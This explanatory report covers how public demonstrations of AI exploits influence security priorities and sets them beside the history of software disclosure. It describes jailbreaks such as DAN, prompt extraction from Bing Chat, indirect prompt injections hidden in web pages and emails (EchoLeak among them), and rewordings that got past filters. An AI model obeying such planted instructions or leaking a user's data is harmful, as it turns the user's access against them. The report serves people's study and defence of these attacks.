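# How public exploit demonstrations shape AI security priorities and investment

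## What a public exploit demonstration is, and how AI flaws differ from software bugs

A public exploit demonstration is published evidence that someone can make an AI system do something its maker meant to prevent. One of the first to reach a large audience began on Reddit in December 2022, within weeks of OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT. A college student who gave only the first name Walker had found a message that made ChatGPT answer as a character called DAN, short for "do anything now". As DAN, the chatbot offered thoughts on Adolf Hitler, blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's assassination and predicted the exact minute at which runaway AI would arrive. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), other users copied the trick and posted their results. Within days, some found that it no longer worked and suspected that OpenAI had blocked it, though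 the company declined to comment. Users reworded the message until it worked again, and the fifth version went viral in February 2023.

Demonstrations now come from hobbyists, university groups, security firms and competitors, as well as students on Reddit. They can influence what AI companies fix, what governments order, what investors fund and what researchers work on.

### The main terms

DAN was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Some of its effects were harmless. Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* (2023) reported that ChatGPT, which could not know the date, said so when asked, while DAN made up a date and time.

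Prompt injection means giving a model instructions that it wrongly follows. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used this form in February 2023 to make Microsoft's new Bing Chat print the confidential instructions that governed its conversations, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in a page, email or file that the model reads for somebody else. Computer scientist Mark Riedl put a note that human visitors couldn't see on a personal website, asking Bing to mention that Riedl was a time travel expert. Bing soon did, according to Schneier on Security's *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024).

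An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code. An agent asked to arrange a lunch can check a calendar and send the invitation. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the system the company built for its Claude models, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas.

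Specialists use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently, though the label matters less than who an attack could harm. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept applying the term to jailbreaks. He defines a jailbreak as an attack on the safety filters inside a model, and a prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with someone else's untrusted text (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). The US standards agency NIST, by contrast, classified jailbreaks under direct prompt injection. In a survey of attacks on agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy.

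### Whom an attack can harm

A jailbreaker usually works alone in a chat window, receives the forbidden answer, and cannot reach other customers' data. In *Security for Large Language Models*, Wagner (2024), a computer scientist at Berkeley, distinguished first-party harm, such as a racist joke told to the person who requested it, from third-party harm, such as a fraudulent email the requester sends to a victim. Wagner thought at the time that jailbreaking was not a great threat to safety, but that this could change if models became capable enough. Wagner also noted that researchers rarely measured how much a jailbroken answer helped a criminal compared with other resources. Anthropic takes third-party harm seriously. Its classifiers mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that unblock a whole class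 of harmful behaviours.

When an attack targets an AI agent, the victim is someone other than the attacker from the start. The user gives the agent access to an inbox, a file store or a browser that is already logged in. The agent then reads text written by an attacker, mistakes part of it for an instruction, and carries it out with the user's permissions, sending data out in a message or a web request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the model to a "confused deputy", a trusted component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own privileges. The attack can therefore do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

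Researchers have shown this repeatedly. Heinzelmann and Port (2025), in *Stealing Emails via Prompt Injections*, attacked an assistant for Google Mail with hidden text that the model interpreted even when the recipient did not interact with the message. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, reported a case in which the attacker only had to share a document with the victim. In July 2026 Willison (2026) described an attack on Claude that extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Willison also quotes a warning from the browser maker Brave that a user logged in to a bank could lose money by asking an AI browser to summarise a Reddit post.

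### Why the same flaw keeps coming back

Many software bugs can be traced to a specific place in the code. SQL injection, which David C uses for comparison, lets an attacker type text into a web form and have the database run it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Once a developer has rewritten the faulty query, that form is no longer open to the attack. Even so, attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after SQL injection was first described, and became rare only after years of breaches.

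A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording.

Jailbreaks have a related cause. Companies teach a model to refuse by rewarding good answers across a large sample of prompts. Wagner points out that this optimises the average case rather than the worst one. An attacker needs only one prompt on which the training failed. Developers can't fix the failure by correcting a line of code, because the model's tendency to refuse is spread over billions of learned numbers.

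The best early measurements of what this means in practice come from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-collecting websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They then took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and tried them on 390 questions in areas that OpenAI's usage policy put off limits. Repeating the test on three versions of the model behind ChatGPT gave these shares of questions answered:

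| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The figure without any jailbreak is high because the list was broad and included legal and financial advice, which the model gave fairly freely. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of questions without a jailbreak and 52% with an average one.

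By November, a jailbreak had become less effective than simply asking, and the model refused even to add one and one when a jailbreak prompt surrounded the sum. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The safeguard seems to have detected the prompts largely regardless of what people were asking, which left it vulnerable to rewording. When the researchers introduced random typing errors into a tenth of the words, the best success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

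Later work suggests that poor filters are only part of the problem. Chat systems mark whether text comes from the developer, the user or the model itself. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models judge the origin of a passage largely by its style, whatever the markers indicate. Willison (2026) reports their central result, that rewriting the attack text to keep its meaning but remove the expected style cut average success from 61% to 10%. The three expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models can really tell the roles apart. Attacks on image classifiers are a discouraging precedent. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, whom Willison also quotes, counted more than 9,000 papers in ten years on small changes that fool these classifiers, and saw very little progress on defences.

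Even so, a company can evidently make successful attacks much rarer and more laborious. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) reports that the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Further testing found two broad families of attack that still worked, and Anthropic redesigned the system. Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the new version without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

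Engineers can, however, repair the software around a model in the ordinary way. Anthropic closed the hole that leaked the user's employer by stopping the agent's page-reading tool from following further links on the pages it fetched. This removed a capability but did not train the model to ignore strangers' instructions, so another tool with outside access could expose the same weakness. Many demonstrations combine a model's weakness with a conventional design mistake, and a vendor can truthfully announce that it has fixed the mistake while the model's weakness remains.

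### Who makes demonstrations, and why

Most of the early jailbreakers were amateurs. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of them had posted only one. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, and the most productive shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

Their motives were mixed and often light-hearted. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, including professors, a game designer, Microsoft and Google staff, and an inventory worker at a weed farm. They found that the main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harms language models might do. The researchers describe the activity as non-malicious, but they recruited people who were already posting openly and then asked for introductions to others, so their sample was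 unlikely to include criminals. Fortune (2023) reported that Alex Albert, a student who wrote many jailbreaks, saw each refusal as a puzzle to solve. The person behind the viral fifth version of DAN told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that part of the point was to see how popular the post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. Others thought the filters were too strict and wanted to show it.

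Prizes have since made the hobby paid work for some people. One contest, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, offered $60,000 in prizes and drew 41,233 submissions, of which 14,448 were confirmed jailbreaks.

Academics gain publications and sometimes credit for naming a class of attack. Greshake and co-authors introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in a 2023 paper and illustrated it with a web page that made Bing Chat talk like a pirate and try to extract the reader's personal information. The accent was optional, as they explained, but it made the result much easier to remember.

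Security vendors that publish exploits also have services to sell. Heinzelmann and Port, of the consultancy ERNW, introduce their email attack by saying that a growing number of customers ask the firm to assess AI applications. Publicity can also get a reaction that a private report does not. Mindgard, another security firm, told OpenAI in May 2026 about a way past ChatGPT's image safeguards. According to Malwarebytes, Mindgard had apparently received no reply when it published on June 22, but OpenAI did respond to the BBC.

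Rival companies also make demonstrations. Brave, which makes its own browser, showed that text too faint for a person to see in a screenshot could carry instructions to Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. A commercial motive affects which products a company tests and which results it publicizes, but it does not make a finding false, and a competitor may understand the product better than most outsiders.

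### What makes one spread

The jailbreaks that spread most widely took almost no effort to repeat. Earlier attacks on machine learning, such as altering an image so that a classifier mislabels it, took technical skill, but anyone who could copy and paste could try the DAN prompt. Little had changed by 2025, when *Anyone Can Jailbreak* described online communities regularly sharing working exploits that took little effort.

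The result also has to be easy to show. A screenshot of a polite chatbot saying something outrageous needs no explanation, and Inie and colleagues note that such images appeared within hours of each major company's release of a new model. A poisoned training set produces no comparable image. It also helps if the target is famous. On FlowGPT, a website where users had to state which model a prompt was for, about 93% of jailbreaks were aimed at OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Walker's first post did well on its own forum but got little notice elsewhere, because ChatGPT was not yet widely known. ChatGPT was widely known by February, but the fifth version also threatened the chatbot with death, so the drama may have contributed as much to its success as the timing did.

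Popularity is a poor measure of danger. When Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from outside the 11 big families, the prompts succeeded 64% of the time on average, close to the 69% for those in the big families, and 16 of the 129 worked on more than 95% of attempts. Some people deliberately kept effective prompts private. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and its users had asked each other not to post it publicly for fear of detection. The public therefore sees a disproportionate share of attacks whose creators wanted an audience.

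### What can follow

The most immediate consequence of a public demonstration is a patch. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun in 2023 that jailbreakers were in effect helping OpenAI build its guardrails by supplying examples. A company that receives many such reports must also decide which ones count as flaws, whom to pay and how long to ask finders to keep quiet. Software firms have long experience with handling reports of flaws, including coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first, and with bugs being given names to get them noticed.

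Governments can restrict access to a model, as the United States did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 in response to a reported jailbreak. Investors may see a market in a frightening video, and researchers may see a problem with a clear score to beat. These responses all draw on limited money and expert time, and critics worry that they leave too little for risks that are hard to show in a screenshot, such as model theft or unnoticed corruption of training data.

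## How publicity shaped software security: disclosure deadlines, named bugs and staged hacks

Software companies had been arguing with outsiders over published flaws for about three decades before ChatGPT appeared. That history is some of the best evidence on the effects of publicity, because researchers have measured how quickly vendors patch flaws with and without publicity.

### From private reports to deadlines

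In the late 1980s, people who found a security flaw usually reported it to the vendor or to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The US government set up CERT/CC after the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers in 1988. The centre passed reports to vendors and usually published nothing until a fix was ready. Many vendors were slow to fix flaws, because flaws that customers hadn't heard of didn't reduce sales, and vendors could dismiss them as theoretical. Meanwhile, administrators unknowingly kept running vulnerable machines.

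In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose members published flaws in detail, often with working attack code, without waiting for the vendor to fix them. This practice was known as full disclosure. Supporters argued that capable attackers probably knew about many of the flaws already, and that publication let administrators protect themselves and embarrassed vendors into acting. Publication also helped attackers who could never have found the flaws themselves. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called full disclosure "information anarchy" in a 2001 essay, after worms such as Code Red had spread through flaws that researchers had described in public.

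By then a compromise was taking shape. In 2000, the security researcher Jeff Forristal, then known only as Rain Forest Puppy, drafted a policy that asked finders to report flaws privately and wait, according to Dark Reading's *Coordinated disclosure, bug bounties help speed patches*. It let them publish on their own if the vendor stopped sending regular updates or failed to produce a patch in a reasonable time. CERT/CC set a 45-day deadline the same year. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, settled on 90 days when it started in 2014.

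Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Vendors seem to work to the deadline. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018, though their patching processes had also improved in other ways over those years.

### Why the threat of publication works

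A vendor pays for all the engineering and testing a patch needs, and takes on the risk that the patch will break something else. If attackers use the flaw, however, customers bear most of the loss, and software licences usually limit what they can recover.

Suppose a patch costs *c*, customers expect to lose *L* if the flaw stays open, and the vendor would lose a share *s* of that amount through cancelled contracts and a damaged reputation. A vendor that considers only its own money will patch when *sL* is greater than *c*. In an invented example, if the patch costs $1 million, the customers' expected loss is $5 million and the vendor's share is 10%, the vendor expects to lose only $500,000 by leaving the flaw open. It therefore doesn't patch, even though the patch would save customers five times what it costs.

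Publication raises *L* because more attackers learn of the flaw, and it raises *s* because customers now know whom to blame. If *L* rises to $8 million and *s* to 25%, doing nothing costs the vendor $2 million and the patch becomes the cheaper choice.

A credible threat to publish can achieve this without the damage. If a vendor believes the finder will publish on day 90, it has a reason to patch on day 80, before customers face the extra attackers. But vendors will believe the threat only if finders sometimes publish unpatched flaws, which exposes the customers of vendors that miss the deadline to those attackers.

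### Whether vendors really patch faster

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested the theory in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq, to see how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), reports the main result as a rate, with disclosure making vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

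For example, if a vendor has a 2% chance each day of patching any flaw that is still open, it will take about 34 days to fix half of its open flaws. If it is 137% more likely to patch, its daily chance is 2.37 times as high, and fixing half takes about 14 days.

Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies. Vendors took longer to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and that its technical analysis was useful to them, so a competent intermediary may speed up a patch without any publicity.

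These figures are observational, since nobody assigned flaws to disclosure or secrecy at random. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, replotted the study's figures for 2001 to 2003 as a survival curve, which shows how many flaws remain unpatched over time. The unadjusted curve seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The study could still be right. If finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors rush to fix those, private reports will look quick to fix even if disclosure would have sped up every fix. The study's result therefore depends on how well its model adjusted for such differences.

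Faster patches also help less if disclosure brings more attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2007), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure*, looked for this effect in records from honeypots, which are decoy computers that log attacks. When a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers can find such a flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced the number of attacks. A patch therefore protects people who install it promptly but can leave the many slower users worse off than before.

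### What a name adds

Vendors and researchers disclose thousands of software flaws a year, and hardly any make the news. Most receive only a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Some become "named vulnerabilities", which their finders or the press publicise under a catchy name, often with a logo and a website. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of the effect publicity has beyond that of disclosure alone.

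Heartbleed made it fashionable to brand software flaws in April 2014. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted connections to a large part of the web, and it let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords. A Google engineer and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently. Codenomicon gave it a name, a website and a bleeding heart logo, and cable news covered it. Christopher Robinson, who later reviewed the history of branded flaws for the open-source software company Red Hat, recalled a parent asking about that "bleedy heart thing".

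The Pew Research Center surveyed American adults later that month and found that 60% had heard of Heartbleed, an unusually high figure for an error in an encryption library. Among internet users, 39% had changed passwords or closed accounts, 29% thought the bug had put their personal information at risk, and 6% thought somebody had stolen it. News of the bug reached people whom a security bulletin never would, and many of them acted, although changing a password achieved little on a site that had not yet patched.

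A patch was enough to fix Heartbleed, but the publicity also led companies to pay for the upkeep of code they had used for years without contributing much. Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's finances, wrote that month that the project usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time. Within weeks, a dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, had each pledged $100,000 a year for at least three years to a new Linux Foundation fund for neglected open-source software. The fund soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

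It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the name. Heartbleed was easy to exploit and affected a large part of the web, so it would have been big news even if it had been known only by its catalogue number. In its guide to coordinated disclosure, CERT/CC says that branding does not make a flaw technically worse but can force vendors to reorder their work and move staff to whatever is being hyped. CERT/CC answers only "Maybe" to the question of whether this is good or bad for internet security.

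A year after Heartbleed, Cox (2015), in *Don't judge the risk by the logo*, set the year's famous flaws beside those that mattered to Red Hat's customers. A selection from that review shows how loosely fame followed danger:

| Flaw | Named? | What Cox reported |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, April 2014 | Yes | Very easy to exploit; attackers used it widely |
| Apache Struts 1, April 2014 | No | Let attackers run code on a server; exploits published |
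| OpenSSL CCS Injection, June 2014 | No | Hard to exploit; no known attacks |
| JBoss Remoting, July 2014 | No | Let attackers run code; public exploit; default settings safe |
| Shellshock, September 2014 | Yes | Malware spread through unpatched systems |
| Poodle, October 2014 | Yes | Hard to exploit; no known attacks |
| Grinch, December 2014 | Yes | Not a vulnerability at all |
| Ghost, January 2015 | Yes | Few programs open to remote attack |
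| Freak, March 2015 | Yes | Hard to exploit; no known attacks |

Cox concluded that the flaws that mattered only partly overlapped with the flaws that got branded. The only two flaws that Cox describes attackers using in earnest, Heartbleed and Shellshock, both had names. This suggests that naming flaws mostly caused false alarms. There is less sign that customers who followed the headlines missed flaws that attackers were using widely.

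Other evidence suggests that companies did miss things, mainly old vulnerabilities. Verizon's 2015 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 99.9% of the exploited vulnerabilities in its data were compromised more than a year after they were catalogued. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, commonly got in through MS08-067, a Windows flaw from 2008 that had a patch but no logo to publicise it. A company that dropped this sort of routine patching to deal with Poodle lost more security than it gained.

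More flaws were also given names as their finders competed for attention. In 2016 the finders of a flaw called Badlock announced it ahead of time with a full marketing campaign, but it turned out to be much less serious than the campaign implied. Robinson wrote that of the many branded flaws of 2020, Red Hat thought only two needed extra guidance for customers. He argued that a name makes a flaw easier to talk about but does not get it fixed faster, noting that scans in 2017 still found more than 200,000 devices vulnerable to Heartbleed. That is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many more devices would have been vulnerable without the publicity. Red Hat also sells calm advice about which flaws matter, and Codenomicon sold security testing, so both had a commercial reason for their views on branding flaws.

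### The Jeep on the highway

A staged hack is a live or filmed attack meant to attract attention. The best-known example, an attack on a Jeep, is useful evidence of publicity's effect because other researchers had already quietly reported much the same danger.

In 2010 a team from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego showed that someone with access to a car's internal network could disable its brakes. The next year the team did it remotely, over the car's cellular connection. The researchers told General Motors, which made the car, and the US road safety regulator, but didn't name the model publicly. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2015 that GM took almost five years to fully protect the affected cars.

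In 2013, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Toyota and a Ford with the journalist Andy Greenberg at the wheel, using laptops plugged into the cars. The manufacturers played down the result because it needed physical access, so the pair looked for a wireless way in and found one in the Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system. For an article and video that Wired published on July 21, 2015, Greenberg drove a Jeep at 70 miles an hour near St. Louis while Miller and Valasek, at Miller's house about ten miles away, turned on the wipers and the radio and then cut the transmission. The Jeep slowed to a crawl on a stretch of highway with no shoulder, and a truck came up behind it.

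Three days later Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The company had known about the research for around nine months and had quietly released a fix the week before. Owners had to install it themselves from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer, and few would have known there was a reason to. Publication changed how the fix reached drivers, because the recall required the company to notify every owner. The cellular carrier Sprint also blocked the route that the attack had used.

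The effect on the law is less clear. On the day the article appeared, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required regulators to set security standards for cars. They can't have written it in response to the video, and Markey had already published a critical report on car security in February. The video's release was a good time to announce the bill, but Congress never passed it.

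Critics called such demonstrations stunt hacking. The simplest complaint was that Miller and Valasek had disabled a car in traffic, among drivers who had not agreed to take part, when a test on an empty track would have proved the same point. Others worried about incentives, because a conference audience will applaud an attack that took two specialists months and that no criminal has ever tried, but may show little interest in a talk on password storage. In 2014 the security executive Dave Aitel had complained about "junk hacking", meaning talks in which people broke into gadgets that everyone already knew were insecure.

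The defence of the filmed hack is that private disclosure had failed. GM had several years of private warning from respected academics, and millions of its cars stayed vulnerable for most of that time. This is a fair answer to the charge that the film was unnecessary, but lack of pressure was only part of GM's problem. The company also had to develop a way to update its cars remotely, which would have taken time even if a video had put it under public pressure. The defence also does not justify holding the demonstration on a public road.

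### PHP2Shell and the alarm of October 2026

The same arguments returned in October 2026 over two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws, soon known together as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer working for the foundation, which supports the language, noticed the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024 while repairing something an outside audit had found. People could imagine an attack, but nobody had a working one. Every proposed repair risked breaking other software, and the security team, which made decisions by consensus, started and stopped work in private for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision process and lack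 of resources.

On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause. Calif was auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted AI models for security work. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. From then on, everyone at the foundation who worked on security made the repair their top priority, eventually working nights and weekends.

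All of this happened in private, so publicity can't explain the change. A working exploit seems to have prompted the change within a day, after a theoretical concern had failed to do so for two years. But the foundation had also formed a new security team in May, and two independent reports on one day strongly suggested that attackers with similar tools might soon find the flaw too. Even so, some of the influence that people attribute to publicity may come from proof that an exploit works.

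The foundation and its partners planned to get fixes to the largest hosting companies before telling anyone else. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) called the process in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, until it broke down at the end. On October 20 the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. PHP's developers announced a release for the next day without giving details, and warned that they might publish it sooner if the details leaked or attacks began (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*).

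Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it, and the foundation said they sped up other people's attempts to build an attack. Early on October 21, the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix before everyone else had it, which gave attackers a chance to study it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up.

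Companies and governments responded by taking hundreds of websites offline, and *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that banks in Japan had gone offline too. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks by October 22, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked.

Security firms struggled to tell whether real attackers, and not just researchers, were exploiting the flaws. Amazon reported attempts from October 17, before the news broke, which suggests that someone had stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Sophos announced a successful attack and then withdrew the claim. Palo Alto Networks linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency but later said it could not confirm the connection. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, dozens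 of experts told Greig (2026) that most published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

The first solid evidence of successful attacks came from honeypots, decoy systems that a researcher at Perplexity had set up to be easy targets. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported on October 26 that attackers had broken into them 35 times. There was still no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

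Views of the alarm differed. In *I want my Wednesday back*, the freelance developer Luitjes (2026) agreed that the flaws were critical and needed patching as soon as possible, but objected to AI security vendors telling people to patch within 15 minutes or face disaster. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) thought coordinated disclosure had largely worked, but also that "We got lucky" because the flaws were so hard to exploit. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria hoped the hype had at least won defenders the support they needed to patch critical systems. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or had overreacted.

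The quiet that followed fits either answer, since nothing may happen after either a good warning or a needless one. An early count by the scanning company Censys helps a little. On October 22, it found more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and only about 1 million on a repaired version. These numbers overstate the danger because some of those sites had other protections. Still, widespread patching can't be the main reason attacks were failing in the first two days. The difficulty of the exploit, which was a matter of luck, explains the failures better.

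Attention was again uneven. Another PHP flaw, which had a number but no nickname, became public two days after the first patches, and PHP was still preparing a fix in mid-November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the November 19 release fixed seven critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. That release drew far less attention.

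Like OpenSSL twelve years earlier, the PHP Foundation was short of money (Reuters, *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, 2026). Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026) reported that the foundation took the opportunity to ask companies that run on PHP to pay for its security. Meanwhile, AI-assisted research was adding to the foundation's workload by bringing in far more reports than before. Between the start of July and mid-October, the security team published 15 CVEs and also handled over 100 reports that were mistaken, duplicates or impossible for the team to reproduce.

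### How much of the bargain applies to AI

AI companies have similar incentives to software vendors. The victims of a software flaw are mostly the vendor's customers, who can complain or leave, but a person who receives a fraudulent email written by a jailbroken model may have no dealings with the model's developer. In the terms used above, *s* is smaller, so the developer has even less reason to spend money on the problem unless somebody draws attention to it.

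Working attacks should also be persuasive in AI security. An engineer at an AI company can put off a memo about what hidden text might do to an email assistant as easily as PHP's developers put off their memory problem, but will find it much harder to ignore a recording of the assistant leaking a customer's messages. Fame is a poor guide to how dangerous a jailbreak is, just as it was for the named bugs of 2014.

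A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user in an afternoon, without giving attackers a copy of the fix to analyze. PHP's developers lack this advantage, and researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never be patched, many because they run versions that no longer get updates. AI companies that let anyone download their models' weights lack it too, because they can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one.

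Disclosure deadlines transfer to AI less well than the other practices. They work when a vendor who tries hard enough can fix the flaw in 45 or 90 days, because publication then does little harm to anyone who has updated. That holds for the ordinary software around a model, such as a tool that follows links it shouldn't. A weakness in the model itself may still be there after 90 days, though harder to exploit, and a published jailbreak gives other people a prompt to reword and try on rival models. Many jailbreaks can also be used by copying and pasting, whereas PHP2Shell stayed mostly harmless for its first week because few people had the skill to turn a description into a reliable attack.

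Software security also has a shared system for sorting reports, in which a flaw gets a CVE number and a severity score on a common scale. Both PHP2Shell flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 before the public knew what they were. Scores for jailbreaks are much newer, and AI companies differ over which behaviours they will accept as flaws. Without an agreed measure, a finder who thinks a company has underrated a report has little recourse except to publicise it.

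## What AI companies change after a public exploit

An AI company that receives a report of an exploit has to reproduce it, judge its severity, choose and deploy a remedy, and then test whether variants of the exploit still work. Companies rarely publish an account of this work, so outsiders depend mostly on timelines published by the people who found the exploits.

### From report to patch

EchoLeak shows how slow the process can be even when both sides cooperate. It let an attacker steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, just by sending the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the victim's own files, follow the instructions in the email and send private data to the attacker's server. The victim did not have to click on anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click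 AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls it the first flaw of this kind in a major AI application, but Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of a leak already found in a dozen products.

Reproducing an attack on a model takes more attempts than reproducing a software bug, because a model may follow a hidden instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. If an attack works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing it work, and needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If 100 attempts in a row fail after a patch, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker who emails 1,000 people would succeed against about 30 of them.

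Severity depends on who can carry out the attack, what the victim has to do, and what the attacker gets. EchoLeak was severe by all three measures. Anyone with the victim's email address could try it, the victim only had to use Copilot normally, and the data at risk included chat history and any company files that Copilot had retrieved. Microsoft rated it critical and gave it a CVE number.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the Copilot flaw, which researchers at the startup Aim Security found and the company reported in January 2025. Aim's technology chief, Adir Gruss, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that this was on the "(very) high side". He said this was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then discovered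 further security issues around the flaw in May. It finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim published its findings on June 11. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

### Blocking, filtering and retraining

The quickest remedy is to block the input used in the exploit. In February 2023, Kevin Liu's trick for extracting Bing Chat's instructions stopped working within days. Liu suspected a small change to a filter and got the instructions again with another method, Ars Technica reported.

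A company can make the block more general by training a classifier to recognise attacks. Copilot already had one, but Aim's researchers got past it with an email that read like ordinary instructions to an employee and didn't mention AI. Ravia explains that injected instructions can be on any topic and in any tone or language, and that good collections of real attacks to train on are scarce. A harder problem is that office email is full of legitimate instructions, such as a request to send over the latest sales figures, so a classifier strict enough to stop every attack would also stop a lot of normal work. OpenAI seems to have accepted a similar trade-off in late 2023, when ChatGPT refused even simple sums inside a jailbreak prompt.

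Output filters check what the system produces. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, because a web address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site, but the filter didn't recognise one standard way of writing links. A second barrier let the user's browser load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from anywhere on request. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, points out that one of Microsoft's own services therefore delivered the data. Microsoft could repair both mistakes in the ordinary way, but filtering still fails if the company overlooks even one route by which data can leave.

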